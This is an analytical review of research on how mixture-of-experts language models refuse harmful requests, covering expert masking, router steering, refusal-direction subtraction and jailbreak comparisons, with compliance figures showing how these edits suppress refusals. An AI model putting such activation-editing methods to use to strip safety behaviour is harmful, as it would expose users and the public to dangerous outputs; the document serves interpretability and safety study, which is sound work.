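The comparison with jailbreak prompts also counts against the idea that a small group of experts controls refusal. If jailbreaks worked mainly by steering tokens away from the control experts, masking those experts should lower refusals about as much as a jailbreak does. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, jailbreak prompts lowered refusals by 48.4 points, more than twice as much as masking did. The two effects were closer in Mixtral, at 23.8 points for jailbreaks and 19.6 for masking.

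### The missing controls

Masking any 12 busy experts might weaken refusal, so the masking test needs a random baseline even more than the probes do. The preprint reports none, and the conference slides for *SAFEX* mention random experts only for the probes. The preprint also doesn't report whether the masked models could still do ordinary tasks, so when they stopped refusing, they may sometimes have produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers.

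The closest thing to a control is a test of the sampling procedure. *SAFEX* also selected 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B without repeated sampling, and masking them lowered refusals by 7 points, from 93.6 to 86.6 per cent. So masking a dozen or so experts does not always lower refusals by 22 points, and the choice of experts matters. But this is one alternative set, chosen by a related method, and it can't replace tests of many random sets of experts that are activated equally often.

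Later work has used stronger tests. In *MESA*, Sun, Huang and colleagues disabled the top 5 or 10 safety experts, and also random experts, in both the original model and one they had retrained. The retrained model consistently resisted this masking better. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports testing whether its chosen experts are sufficient as well as necessary.

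*SAFEX* also argues that MoE models are more fragile than dense ones. Jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but by only 27.8 points in Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the same family. The two models are similar in total size, but the MoE model uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, while the dense one uses all of its roughly 32 billion. The MoE model may be easier to jailbreak because it does about a tenth of the computation on each token, in which case a small dense model might do just as badly.

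The other MoE models fit this explanation loosely. Mixtral has by far the most active parameters of the four, and jailbreaks reduced its refusal rate the least. Its drop of 23.8 points was also smaller than that of dense Qwen3-32B. But Mixtral refused the least to begin with, and four models are too few to separate the effect of active parameters from that of training. A better test would compare an MoE model with two dense models, one matching its active parameter count and the other its total, all with the same safety training.

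### Why masking doesn't measure an expert's contribution

When researchers mask an expert, the router selects another in its place, so the effect also depends on the replacement. In the four-expert example, the first expert supplied 1.2 of the 1.4 that the layer added along the refusal direction, and its replacement added nothing.

Suppose this time that the replacement, the third expert, has an output with a component of 1.5. If masking the first expert gives the second (whose component is 0.5) a weight of 0.6 and the third a weight of 0.4, they add

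$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.9$$

The stream leaves the layer at 3.9 instead of 4.4, a drop of only 0.5, although the masked expert had supplied 1.2. The third expert made up 0.6 of the 0.7 difference, and the second made up the other 0.1 because its weight rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

Masking can also overstate an expert's contribution. If the third expert's output had a component of −1.5, the layer would add 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the stream would be 1.7 lower than without masking, a larger drop than the first expert's whole contribution. Masking therefore measures the combined effect of removing an expert and routing to its replacement.

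So the 22-point fall in Qwen3-30B-A3B reflects both the loss of the 12 experts and the effect of their replacements. The 12 experts may have contributed to many more refusals than the fall suggests, if their replacements restored some of them, or to fewer, if the replacements pushed the model towards answering. Telling these cases apart would require removing an expert's output without letting the router replace it.

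### How much a layer can lose

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed experts in this way, but they measured general text prediction, not refusal. They ran OLMoE on Wikipedia text and, for one token and one layer at a time, set the outputs of some of the eight active experts to zero, starting with the highest-weighted. They then measured the rise in the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. A rise of 0.1 means that this probability falls by roughly 10 per cent.

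Removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 on average in the five layers tested from the first ten. The last layer was more sensitive, with an average rise of 0.155 after two removals and 0.431 after seven.

But even in the last layer, the median rise in loss after seven removals was below 0.02. A small number of tokens made the average high. For the worst-affected 5 per cent of tokens, the loss rose by at least 2.6, which cuts the probability of the correct token to a fourteenth or less of its earlier value. In the other layers, the cutoff for the worst-affected 5 per cent was at most 0.71.

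Engmann and colleagues call this redundancy, which could have two causes. The remaining expert may have much the same effect as the seven missing ones, or the layer may matter little for that token because the residual stream already carries most of what the model needs, as in the four-expert example. The audit doesn't distinguish between the two, but either would help explain why refusals can survive the loss of a few experts.

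The heavy tail is a reason for caution because, if refusal depends on a few decisive tokens, those could be among the sensitive ones. An expert could then matter a great deal for refusal even if it is dispensable for nearly all text. *SAFEX* also masked its experts at every token, and often several at once, so small losses could add up to an effect that removing experts from one layer at one token would not show.

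In the same audit, Engmann and colleagues tested whether researchers can shortlist important experts using any of four statistics, including how often the router picks an expert. At each of 200 tokens, they removed the active expert ranked highest on a statistic, separately removed the one ranked lowest, and compared the increases in loss. They did this in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. After correction for the number of tests, removing the higher-ranked expert did not reliably increase loss more in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model.

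The only measure that worked was the weight the router gave an expert on a particular token, which weakly predicted the expert's importance, and only in OLMoE's last layer. Averages over a whole set of text lose this information.

*SAFEX* builds its shortlist from averages of this kind. Its masking results show that the shortlist contains experts that matter for refusal, but the list may miss other important experts that the router rarely picks. Marbut and colleagues similarly found that the outputs of experts that stand out in routing statistics did not reliably give effective steering directions.

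### Steering the router towards safer answers

Researchers can also promote experts instead of disabling them. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, paired harmful prompts with a refusal and with a harmful answer, and measured how often the router picked each expert on the tokens of the two responses. They scored each expert by the difference:

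$$\Delta_i = p_i^{\text{refusal}} - p_i^{\text{harmful answer}}$$

An expert scores 0.2 if the router picks it for 30 per cent of the tokens in refusals and 10 per cent of those in harmful answers. Because both kinds of response are to the same prompt, this method controls for the topic of the request much better than comparing harmful with harmless prompts.

The method used to identify refusal experts doesn't control for the wording of the response. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the single token "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most associated with refusal. Many of these experts may specialise in apologetic language and activate because the model has already begun to refuse.

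Fayyaz and colleagues tried to make models safer by raising the router's scores for 5 to 20 of the experts associated with refusal, so that those experts ran on every token. They tested six models on three sets of direct harmful requests and one set of 60 jailbreak prompts, and used a separate classifier to judge whether each response was safe. Both refusals and harmless answers counted as safe.

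The largest gain was on the jailbreak prompts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where safe responses rose from 7 to 27 per cent, an increase of about 12 prompts. In Mixtral, they rose from 66 to 80 per cent on one set of direct requests and by 3 to 5 percentage points on the other sets. The other four models already responded safely to at least 93 per cent of the prompts in every set, so the test could show little improvement in them.

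Qwen3-30B-A3B still gave unsafe responses to 73 per cent of the jailbreak prompts when the promoted experts ran on every token. With or without steering, no model refused any of 100 harmless requests with alarming verbs, such as one about how to "capture" precious moments. If the promoted experts were sufficient for refusal, forcing them to run should have made the models refuse harmless requests too, as adding a refusal direction did in the dense models that Arditi and colleagues studied. More likely, the promoted experts strengthen a tendency to refuse that depends on the vectors they receive, which are shaped by attention and earlier layers.

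Fayyaz and colleagues also steered the models in the opposite direction. Safe responses to direct requests fell by 41 points on one set in Mixtral, but hardly at all in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they fell by 12 to 36 points, although the team changed many times more experts than *SAFEX* had masked. The two studies chose experts and scored responses differently, but the comparison suggests that disabling more experts has a diminishing effect.

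Unlike the *SAFEX* preprint, this study includes a random baseline for its intervention. In gpt-oss-120b, changing three random sets of experts left safe responses at 100 per cent, while changing the same number of selected experts lowered them to zero. However, safe responses fell to zero only when the requests also contained a jailbreak. Under the same steering, the model still responded safely to 90 per cent of direct requests. The baseline supports the claim that the choice of experts matters, but the drop to zero seems to be a joint effect of the experts and the jailbreak.

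Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that safety is a distinct task for the router, handled by a small network of experts. The 90 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the strong form of that claim, since most refusals survived when the supposed network was disabled. Their explanation of why disabling experts does less damage than promoting them points to redundancy instead. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, promoting experts damaged fluency much sooner than disabling the same number did. They suggest that the model can often use similar experts in place of the disabled ones, and that training the router to balance its use of experts prepares the model for this.

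## How much of the refusal signal one expert carries

When researchers mask an expert, the router replaces it with another, so the result reflects both the loss of one expert and the addition of the other. Steering a layer doesn't change that layer's routing. In a June 2026 study, revised in October, Marbut and colleagues kept every expert running and took a direction from the output of a single expert. They then tested whether subtracting that direction removed refusal as effectively as subtracting one taken from the whole layer's output.

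The study reports that one expert recovers 78 per cent of the whole-layer effect on average in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE. The figure drops to about 73 per cent after a correction the study leaves out, and to 45 per cent if the expert has to be in the layer the whole-layer method uses. These percentages don't measure how much of the refusal signal one expert supplies.

### What a whole-layer vector contains

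Because each layer adds its attention output and its experts' output to the incoming residual stream, a difference in means computed from the layer's output has three parts:

$$v_{\text{layer}} = v_{\text{earlier}} + v_{\text{attention}} + v_{\text{experts}}$$

The first term contains everything that earlier layers added, including their experts' outputs. If subtracting $v_{\text{layer}}$ stops a model from refusing, any of the three terms could be responsible.

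The last term splits further into one contribution per expert, and an expert can contribute in two ways. Suppose, to keep things simple, that an expert has router weight $g_1$ and output component $E_1$ on every harmful prompt, and $g_0$ and $E_0$ on every harmless one. Its contribution is

$$g_1E_1 - g_0E_0 = \frac{g_1+g_0}{2}(E_1 - E_0) + (g_1 - g_0)\frac{E_1+E_0}{2}$$

The first part is large if the expert's output differs between harmful and harmless requests, and the second if the router uses the expert more for one kind than the other. For example, an expert with a constant weight of 0.25, whose component rises from 1.0 to 3.4 on harmful requests, contributes 0.6 through its output alone. The contribution is also 0.6, but entirely from routing, if the component stays at 2.0 and the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

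Marbut and colleagues built each expert's vector by recording what the expert would output on every prompt, even where the router would not have picked it, and taking the difference in means. This gives a usable average for experts that rarely run. But the vector describes what the expert would output if it ran, which may be very different from what it adds in ordinary use.

### The comparison

The study compares whole-layer steering with four expert-level methods. Two subtract a vector from one expert, and the other two combine the vectors of all the experts that the router picks for a token. In each pair, one method can take its vector from different layers and token positions, while the other must use the site selected by the whole-layer method. This tests separately whether expert outputs contain a direction that works anywhere and whether they account for the whole-layer effect at that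 site.

Despite its name, the free one-expert search covered only experts that the router selected at very different rates on harmful and harmless prompts, the kind that other studies call safety experts.

Marbut and colleagues tested each method on three models, using 100 harmful requests. They tested each model under three conditions, for nine settings in total: no system prompt (text that a developer places before the user's request), a one-line instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a longer set of safety guidelines written for Llama 2. GPT-4o sorted the outputs into full responses, refusals and non-responses.

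Whole-layer steering worked in all nine, with compliance rates between 66 and 94 per cent, so sparse routing does not protect a model from this kind of intervention. The table gives the compliance rates for all methods, pooled over the three conditions.

| Model | Unmodified | Whole layer | One expert, free | All experts, free | One expert, same site | All experts, same site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
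| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 81% | 58% | 55% | 38% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20% | 82% | 60% | 68% | 18% | 32% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 50% | 92% | 85% | 78% | 90% | 71% |

Marbut and colleagues summarise these results with the recovered effect, the compliance rate under an expert-level method divided by the rate under whole-layer steering. It averages 78 per cent for the free methods. At the whole-layer site, it averages 54 per cent for one expert and 61 per cent for all experts.

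The averages combine very different results across models. In Mixtral, compliance rose from 18 to 60 per cent when the one-expert method searched for a location instead of using a fixed one. In OLMoE, searching did slightly worse than using the fixed location. The search left out most experts, and the team chose the final vector using short outputs for only 25 prompts, so it could easily miss the best one.

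The one-expert method may also work better when it has more experts to choose from, because a larger pool gives it a better chance of finding a vector that happens to work. At the fixed site, it could choose among 8 experts in Mixtral, 32 in gpt-oss-20b and 64 in OLMoE, and its success rises in the same order. Marbut and colleagues suggest instead that Mixtral's few large experts have had to stay generalists, which fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues that Mixtral's routing follows syntax more than subject. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

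### Why recovery is not a share

One expert can recover 78 per cent while carrying much less than 78 per cent of the signal, because the researchers tune the strength of the steering. Suppose an expert adds only 0.1 along the refusal direction when the model reads a harmful request. If its vector points the right way, subtracting 40 times that amount removes 4.0 from the stream, including what attention and earlier layers added. The test therefore shows whether an expert's output reveals a useful direction, but it doesn't measure how much the expert normally adds along that direction.

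Using more experts lowered compliance in two tests, which would not be expected if each expert held a share of the refusal signal. At the fixed site in OLMoE, using one expert gave 90 per cent compliance, and using all of them gave 71 per cent. In gpt-oss-20b, Marbut and colleagues combined the vectors of two experts, and compliance fell to 5 per cent or less under every system prompt, far below the results for single experts. They suspect the problem was simply adding two separately chosen vectors.

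The masking experiments in *SAFEX*, by contrast, removed experts that were running normally, and most refusals remained. Both results can be true, because an expert that isn't necessary for refusal may still provide a direction that is sufficient to undo it.

### The missing baseline

Another problem with the recovered effect is that it counts requests the model would have answered anyway. Without a system prompt, unmodified Mixtral complies with 46 per cent of the harmful requests. Steering from one expert at the whole-layer site gives 45 per cent, and whole-layer steering gives about 92. Dividing 45 by 92 gives a recovered effect of 49 per cent, even though steering from one expert did not raise compliance.

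The usual remedy is to subtract the baseline from both numbers:

$$\text{corrected recovery} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}} - C_{\text{unmodified}}}{C_{\text{layer}} - C_{\text{unmodified}}}$$

where $C$ is a compliance rate. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) define recovery in this way when they test how much of a model's behaviour a subset of its components explains. Their baseline is the model with all the components under study disabled. The equivalent here is the model without steering. For one expert in Mixtral, the formula gives (45 − 46) / (92 − 46), or about −2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero with 100 prompts.

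The correction lowers average recovery for one expert over the nine settings from 78 to about 73 per cent when the method is free, and from 54 to about 45 per cent at the whole-layer site.

| Model | One expert, free | All experts, free | One expert, same site | All experts, same site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 72% | 68% | 47% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 77% | −3% | 19% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 83% | 67% | 95% | 50% |

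The correction changes nothing for gpt-oss-20b, which refused every request before steering. It has the largest effect when all the experts are used at the whole-layer site, where it lowers the average across the three models from 61 per cent to about 47. After the correction, using all the experts there no longer appears better than using one.

The claim that expert outputs contain a usable direction holds up fairly well after the correction. One expert accounts for about half of the effect at the whole-layer site only in gpt-oss-20b. In OLMoE, one expert recovers nearly all of the effect, and in Mixtral it recovers none.

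### What safety prompts change

Expert-level steering at the whole-layer site worked worse when the system prompt asked for safety. Recovery averaged 76 per cent without a system prompt and about 49 per cent with either of the two safety prompts, counting both fixed-site methods. (The text of the study gives 46 per cent for the second figure, which matches the one-expert method alone.)

These figures also lack the baseline correction, which matters more here because safety prompts lower the unmodified model's compliance too. When one expert in Mixtral is steered, compliance drops from 45 per cent without a system prompt to an average of 4 or 5 per cent with a safety prompt, so uncorrected recovery falls from 49 to about 6 per cent. The unmodified model's compliance also drops, from 46 to about 7 per cent. The expert's vector did not raise compliance in either condition, so there was no steering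 effect for the safety prompt to remove.

Mixtral accounts for about half of the fall in the one-expert average, so the published comparison overstates how much safety prompts weaken expert-level steering, though they still seem to weaken it somewhat. Marbut and colleagues also report strong system prompt effects in gpt-oss-20b, where the baseline is zero and the correction changes nothing.

### Two pathways for refusal?

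To explain the effect of system prompts, Marbut and colleagues propose that the experts hold the refusal behaviour a model learned in training, while attention carries refusal that the context calls for, for example through an instruction in the system prompt. *SAFEX* also attributes refusal to two sources, but both are groups of experts.

The argument for the hypothesis is that only attention can bring information from the system prompt to later tokens, and the whole-layer vector includes attention's output while the expert vectors do not. If safety prompts make a model refuse through attention, they should weaken expert-level steering but not whole-layer steering. This is roughly the pattern in gpt-oss-20b.

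The study does not test this directly, because none of its methods steers with the attention block's output alone. At the fixed site, the expert vectors leave out $v_{\text{earlier}} + v_{\text{attention}}$, and $v_{\text{earlier}}$ includes the output of the experts in every earlier layer. If attention in an early layer brought in the system prompt's instruction and experts in the next few layers turned it into a refusal signal, the expert vectors at the fixed site would still miss that signal.

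A simple threshold could also produce the pattern without a second pathway, because the steering method that subtracts less would fail first. Suppose a model refuses when the component along the refusal direction is above 4.0, and a harmful request brings it to 5.0. Expert-level steering subtracts 1.5 and whole-layer steering subtracts 3.5, leaving 3.5 and 1.5, so the model complies in both cases. If a safety prompt then raises the component by 1.0, expert-level steering leaves 4.5 and the model refuses, but whole-layer steering leaves 2.5 and the model still complies.

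Some evidence suggests that system prompts act like a general push of this kind. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, and measured each model's ability to tell unsafe from safe requests separately from its overall willingness to refuse. The kind of prompt accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in willingness that other factors left unexplained, but only 8 per cent for the ability to tell requests apart. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that safety prompts moved models' internal representations of requests towards refusal without clearly improving the recognition of harm.

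A push that affects harmful and harmless requests equally cancels out when researchers subtract the average for one group from the average for the other, so the whole-layer vector would not contain it either. Whole-layer steering still worked under safety prompts, perhaps because it pushes far enough in the other direction, as in the threshold example, and not because it removes what the system prompt added.

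Work on dense models partly supports the hypothesis. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) made the split that is missing here by removing the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention blocks and feed-forward networks in four models. They looked for a subset of these components that was enough to reproduce the effect of whole-stream steering. Subsets containing 28 to 48 per cent of the components before the steering site reproduced 88 to 101 per cent of that effect, and every subset included both attention blocks and feed-forward networks.

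Attention blocks made the largest single contributions to the direction in all four models, while the feed-forward contributions were smaller and more spread out. Much of what the expert vectors lack therefore plausibly comes from attention. But Siu and colleagues did not vary the system prompt, so their result provides little evidence about whether attention handles refusals that come from context.

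The other half of the hypothesis, that experts hold trained refusal, is consistent with a comparison of 18 dense models before and after chat training. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) found that chat training increased the feed-forward networks' net push towards refusal words on harmful prompts in all 18 models. It increased attention's net push in 12. Whether the experts in an MoE model play the same role as these feed-forward networks is an open question.

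A direct test would be to steer with the attention block's vector at the whole-layer site, with and without a safety prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the vector should recover more of the effect with the safety prompt than without it. If a threshold alone explains the results, the vector should lose strength with the safety prompt, as the expert vectors did.

### Routing counts are a poor guide

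If the experts that the router selects most often on harmful prompts drive refusal, their vectors should steer the model better than those of other experts. Marbut and colleagues tested this by comparing experts whose routing differed greatly between harmful and harmless prompts with experts drawn at random from the rest. Both groups had already passed a preliminary screen for steering potential, so the comparison measures what the routing counts add to that screen.

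The counts helped only in gpt-oss-20b. Without a system prompt, vectors from the first pool produced an average compliance rate of 32 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the random pool. The first pool also did better under both safety prompts. In OLMoE the pools were about equal. In Mixtral under the short safety prompt, the random pool did much better, with 21 per cent compliance compared with 4 per cent for the first pool.

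Across all experts, the routing difference was also only weakly correlated with a measure of how strongly the vector suppressed refusal words, with correlations from −0.35 to 0.32 over the nine settings. Marbut and colleagues also identified the expert at the whole-layer site whose vector was most similar to the whole-layer vector. In gpt-oss-20b, that expert ranked between 56th and 288th of 768 by routing difference, depending on the system prompt, and in OLMoE between 134th and 269th of 1,024. Shortlisting experts by routing would therefore probably have missed it.

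The similar experts were not especially good for steering, though. Before the baseline correction, their vectors recovered 60 per cent of the whole-layer effect, compared with 54 per cent for the ordinary one-expert search at the same site. After the correction, both recovered about 46 per cent on the pooled rates.

The formula for an expert's contribution helps explain the mismatch. Routing counts track $g_1 - g_0$, the change in how much the router uses an expert, while the expert vectors track $E_1 - E_0$, the change in the expert's output. Either change can be large when the other is close to zero. The topic confound also affects the routing counts and may affect the vectors.

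The routing difference in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b looks less concentrated when the count includes every expert that runs. Marbut and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when the difference is spread more evenly. Without a system prompt, the fuller count raised entropy from 1.66 to 2.80 in OLMoE and from 1.42 to 2.20 in gpt-oss-20b. Entropy stayed at about 3.2 in Mixtral, where no small group of experts had stood out in the original count. Some concentration remains in gpt-oss-20b, the only model where the routing counts were of any use.

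### Lost refusals that are not answers

The three models produced no non-responses when unmodified, but many under expert-level steering. The table shows the results for one expert at the whole-layer site, again pooled over the three system-prompt conditions.

| Model | Refusals, unmodified | Refusals, steered | Full responses, steered | Non-responses, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 3% | 38% | 59% |
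| Mixtral 8x7B | 80% | 48% | 18% | 35% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 50% | 7% | 90% | 3% |

The conclusion therefore depends on whether compliance or refusals are measured. In Mixtral, one expert's vector removed two fifths of refusals but did not change compliance, because incoherent or evasive text replaced them. In gpt-oss-20b, it left fewer refusals than whole-layer steering did (3 per cent against 9), but most of the responses that replaced them were not answers.

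The compliance rate is a safer measure than the refusal rate, since a damaged model also stops refusing, but it may be too strict. Many non-responses contained leaked reasoning about the request, in some cases about how to respond without breaking the safety rules. Marbut and colleagues suggest that training on safety and on chat format may have entangled the two, so that steering against refusal also disrupts the format. If so, some of these outputs come from a model that has lost both its refusal and its formatting, and the compliance rate does not count them.

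The GPT-4o judge was also least reliable at telling full responses from non-responses. Six people labelled a sample of about 750 outputs, and 84.5 per cent of the time they agreed with the judge on whether an output was a full response. Of the 147 outputs that people called non-responses, the judge counted 56 as full responses. Expert-level steering produces most of the non-responses, so this error probably makes the steering look somewhat more successful than it was.

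The choice of steering strength adds further uncertainty. Compliance did not rise steadily with strength, and a small change could turn a model's answers into non-responses. Marbut and colleagues tried a limited set of strengths and acknowledge that others might have worked better. A low recovery could therefore mean that an expert's output lacks a good direction, or that they did not try the right strength for it.

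The results for gpt-oss-20b have two more limitations. The team ran the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which matters less than it would for most models because OpenAI did the final stage of training with the experts' weights already compressed to about that precision. The larger limitation is that the team made the model skip the written reasoning it normally does before answering, so that they could measure refusal at the first word of the answer. After reasoning, the model may refuse through a different mechanism, with many more tokens for attention to draw on, and the experiment can't show how much one expert would matter then.

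## From recognising harm to refusing: what happens at each depth

Steering with a single expert's vector shows that the expert's output can undo refusal, but it does not show at which layer refusal is settled. Researchers can trace this by examining the residual stream after each layer. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers, harmful and harmless content can be told apart in the residual stream by layer 7, but refusal seems to be settled only around layer 20. Dense models show a similar delay, so sparse routing is probably not the cause.

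### Three ways to read a layer

Training a separate linear probe at each layer shows how early the residual stream contains information about harm, but not whether the model uses it. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a direction in each of 12 small models from 100 labelled examples per class. The average AUROC was 0.982, meaning that a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one about 98 per cent of the time. Some were base models without chat training, and others were chat models that no longer refused. A probe can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even in a model that rarely refuses anything.

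The second method, early readout (also called the logit lens), looks for refusal instead of harm. At the end of a model, a normalisation step and a matrix turn the stream into a score for every possible next token. Early readout applies these two steps to the stream from an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Weng and colleagues use it to measure refusal evidence. If $z_r(h)$ is the score that the stream $h$ gives to token $r$, $\mathcal{R}$ is a list of tokens typical of refusals and $\mathcal{C}$ a list typical of compliance, then

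$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

A value of 2.3 means that the refusal tokens are together about ten times as likely as the compliance tokens. The change in this value across a block measures how much the block pushes the model towards refusing.

Early readout leaves out the later layers, which may cancel the signal. It also misses a decision that the residual stream encodes in a form other than refusal words, so a low value at a middle layer doesn't show that the model is undecided.

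Only interventions can show that a layer matters. Besides steering, researchers use activation patching, which replaces a block's output with its output from a different run. Weng and colleagues patched attention blocks, which shifted the refusal evidence at the end of the model. Resetting the later feed-forward networks to their original outputs removed much more of this shift than resetting the later attention blocks did. Early attention therefore affects refusal largely through the feed-forward networks that follow it.

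Interventions have limits too. Steering can work at layer 12, for example, even if the signal comes from earlier layers.

### The decision in gpt-oss-20b

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026), a paper for the HCI International conference, traces the decision to refuse through every layer of gpt-oss-20b. Only the institute's own summary is available, and it gives no sample sizes and few details of the controls.

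By layer 7, a probe distinguished harmful from harmless content with 91 per cent accuracy. Steering was most effective at layers 12 to 17, both for suppressing refusals and for inducing them. The refusal settled around layer 20 and was harder to change after that. Steering the last layer had no effect. COAI Research calls the 13 layers between recognition and refusal the "knowing-acting gap".

COAI Research built a set of paired prompts for evaluation, and the probe's 91 per cent accuracy would be strong evidence that the model represents harm by layer 7 if it was measured on well-matched pairs. Schwarz found that harmful and harmless requests are much harder to tell apart when they share a topic and similar wording. On unmatched prompts, the probe could get much of its accuracy from the topic.

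The size of the gap is also less certain than its existence. The gap starts at the layer where one measure is high and ends at the layer where a different measure settles, so its size depends on both cut-offs. If recognition required 95 per cent accuracy, the gap would probably start later and be shorter.

The steering results fit the same order of events. Steering at layers 12 to 17 acts before the refusal has settled and leaves several layers to turn it into words. COAI Research attributes the failure at the last layer to that layer reversing much of the accumulated safety signal as it prepares the output. A strong enough vector pointing towards refusal words could still cause a refusal if added there, because only the normalisation and the final matrix come afterwards. The direction the team used probably no longer points towards those words by that layer.

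Steering was far less effective when the prompt included the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. The strong control in the middle layers therefore seems to come from prompts without the template, which is not how people usually run the model.

gpt-oss-20b usually reasons before it answers, so the decision whether to refuse spreads over many tokens, each with its own pass through the 24 layers. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers from each trace. gpt-oss-20b's answers from the same trace complied to almost the same degree, with an average standard deviation of 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

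This alone doesn't show that the reasoning determines the outcome, because gpt-oss-20b refuses most such prompts whatever it writes first. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore took 32 prompts where different reasoning traces led to different outcomes, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and let the model continue from there ten times. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became fixed gradually as the reasoning went on, whereas in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a dense model, the first few sentences largely fixed it. So on prompts like these, no layer at the end of the prompt can settle whether gpt-oss-20b refuses.

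### Harm features that are necessary but not sufficient

COAI Research also trained transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with simpler features, and found features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing these features eliminated refusal, but adding them to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strength.

This pattern can arise if refusal requires a combination of features. Suppose a later layer adds $4ab$ along the refusal direction, where $a$ is the activity of a feature for poisons and $b$ is the activity of a feature for an intended victim. A request for help with poisoning someone has $a = b = 1$, so the layer adds 4. Removing the poison feature reduces that amount to 0, so the feature is necessary. A request for a cake recipe has $a = b = 0$, and raising $a$ to 10 still adds nothing, because $b$ is 0.

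More mundane explanations are also possible. The features may have been added at the wrong tokens, or removing them may have damaged the model, as some steering did in Marbut and colleagues' experiments. Removing equally active features unrelated to harm would test for such damage.

A difference-in-means direction is more likely to be sufficient than a single feature, because in the example it includes both $a$ and $b$ as well as the 4 they jointly produce.

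Even so, a direction that separates classes well may work poorly for steering. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* compares three directions in gpt-oss-120b, the larger counterpart of gpt-oss-20b. The refusal direction separated the two classes best, but steering with it made the model deliberate endlessly.

### How many layers can share one direction

In gpt-oss-20b, one direction at one layer gave strong control over refusal. COAI Research reports that a rank-one approximation, which keeps a single direction, performed almost as well as the full steering vector, with a difference of fractions of a percentage point. An averaged vector is already a single direction, so the comparison is informative only if the full version combined several directions or varied between prompts.

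Changing one direction at one layer can reverse a decision built up over many layers because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose that each of 20 layers adds 0.2 along the refusal direction on a harmful prompt, and that the model refuses if the final total is above 3.5. The total is normally 4.0, so it refuses. Subtracting the 3.0 that has built up by the end of layer 15 leaves only the 1.0 that the last five layers add, so the model complies. Disabling any one layer instead removes only 5 per cent of the total, leaving 3.8, and the model still refuses.

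Work on how models compute the refusal direction supports this account. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* measures how sensitive the direction is to activations in early layers, and finds features there that relate to the content of the prompt. Many different features can therefore contribute to one direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 sets of four contrasting prompts to compare refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions that a model can't answer. It finds that both kinds share a refusal direction, and that features specific to each kind appear mainly in the upper layers. The paper describes this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later.

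COAI Research concludes from its result that safety training produces a thin boundary instead of deep, distributed robustness. The thin boundary is a weakness if someone can edit the model's activations. But the example shows that a widely distributed computation can also have a thin boundary, so we can't infer from the result how many layers or experts contribute to refusal.

A single direction also seems to control refusal less strongly when a model reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from four reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b. All four complied with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in models that don't reason, and scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent.

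### Separate signals for harm and refusal

If recognising harm and refusing are different steps, they may have different representations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this in dense chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. The model can attend to the full request from either position. The team chose these positions after noticing that models refused much less often without the template tokens that follow the request.

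To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues added the two mismatched cases, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests lay closer to the other harmful ones. At the end of the template, they lay closer to the accepted harmless ones. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

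Computing a direction at each position gives a harm direction and a refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two effects apart, the team added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

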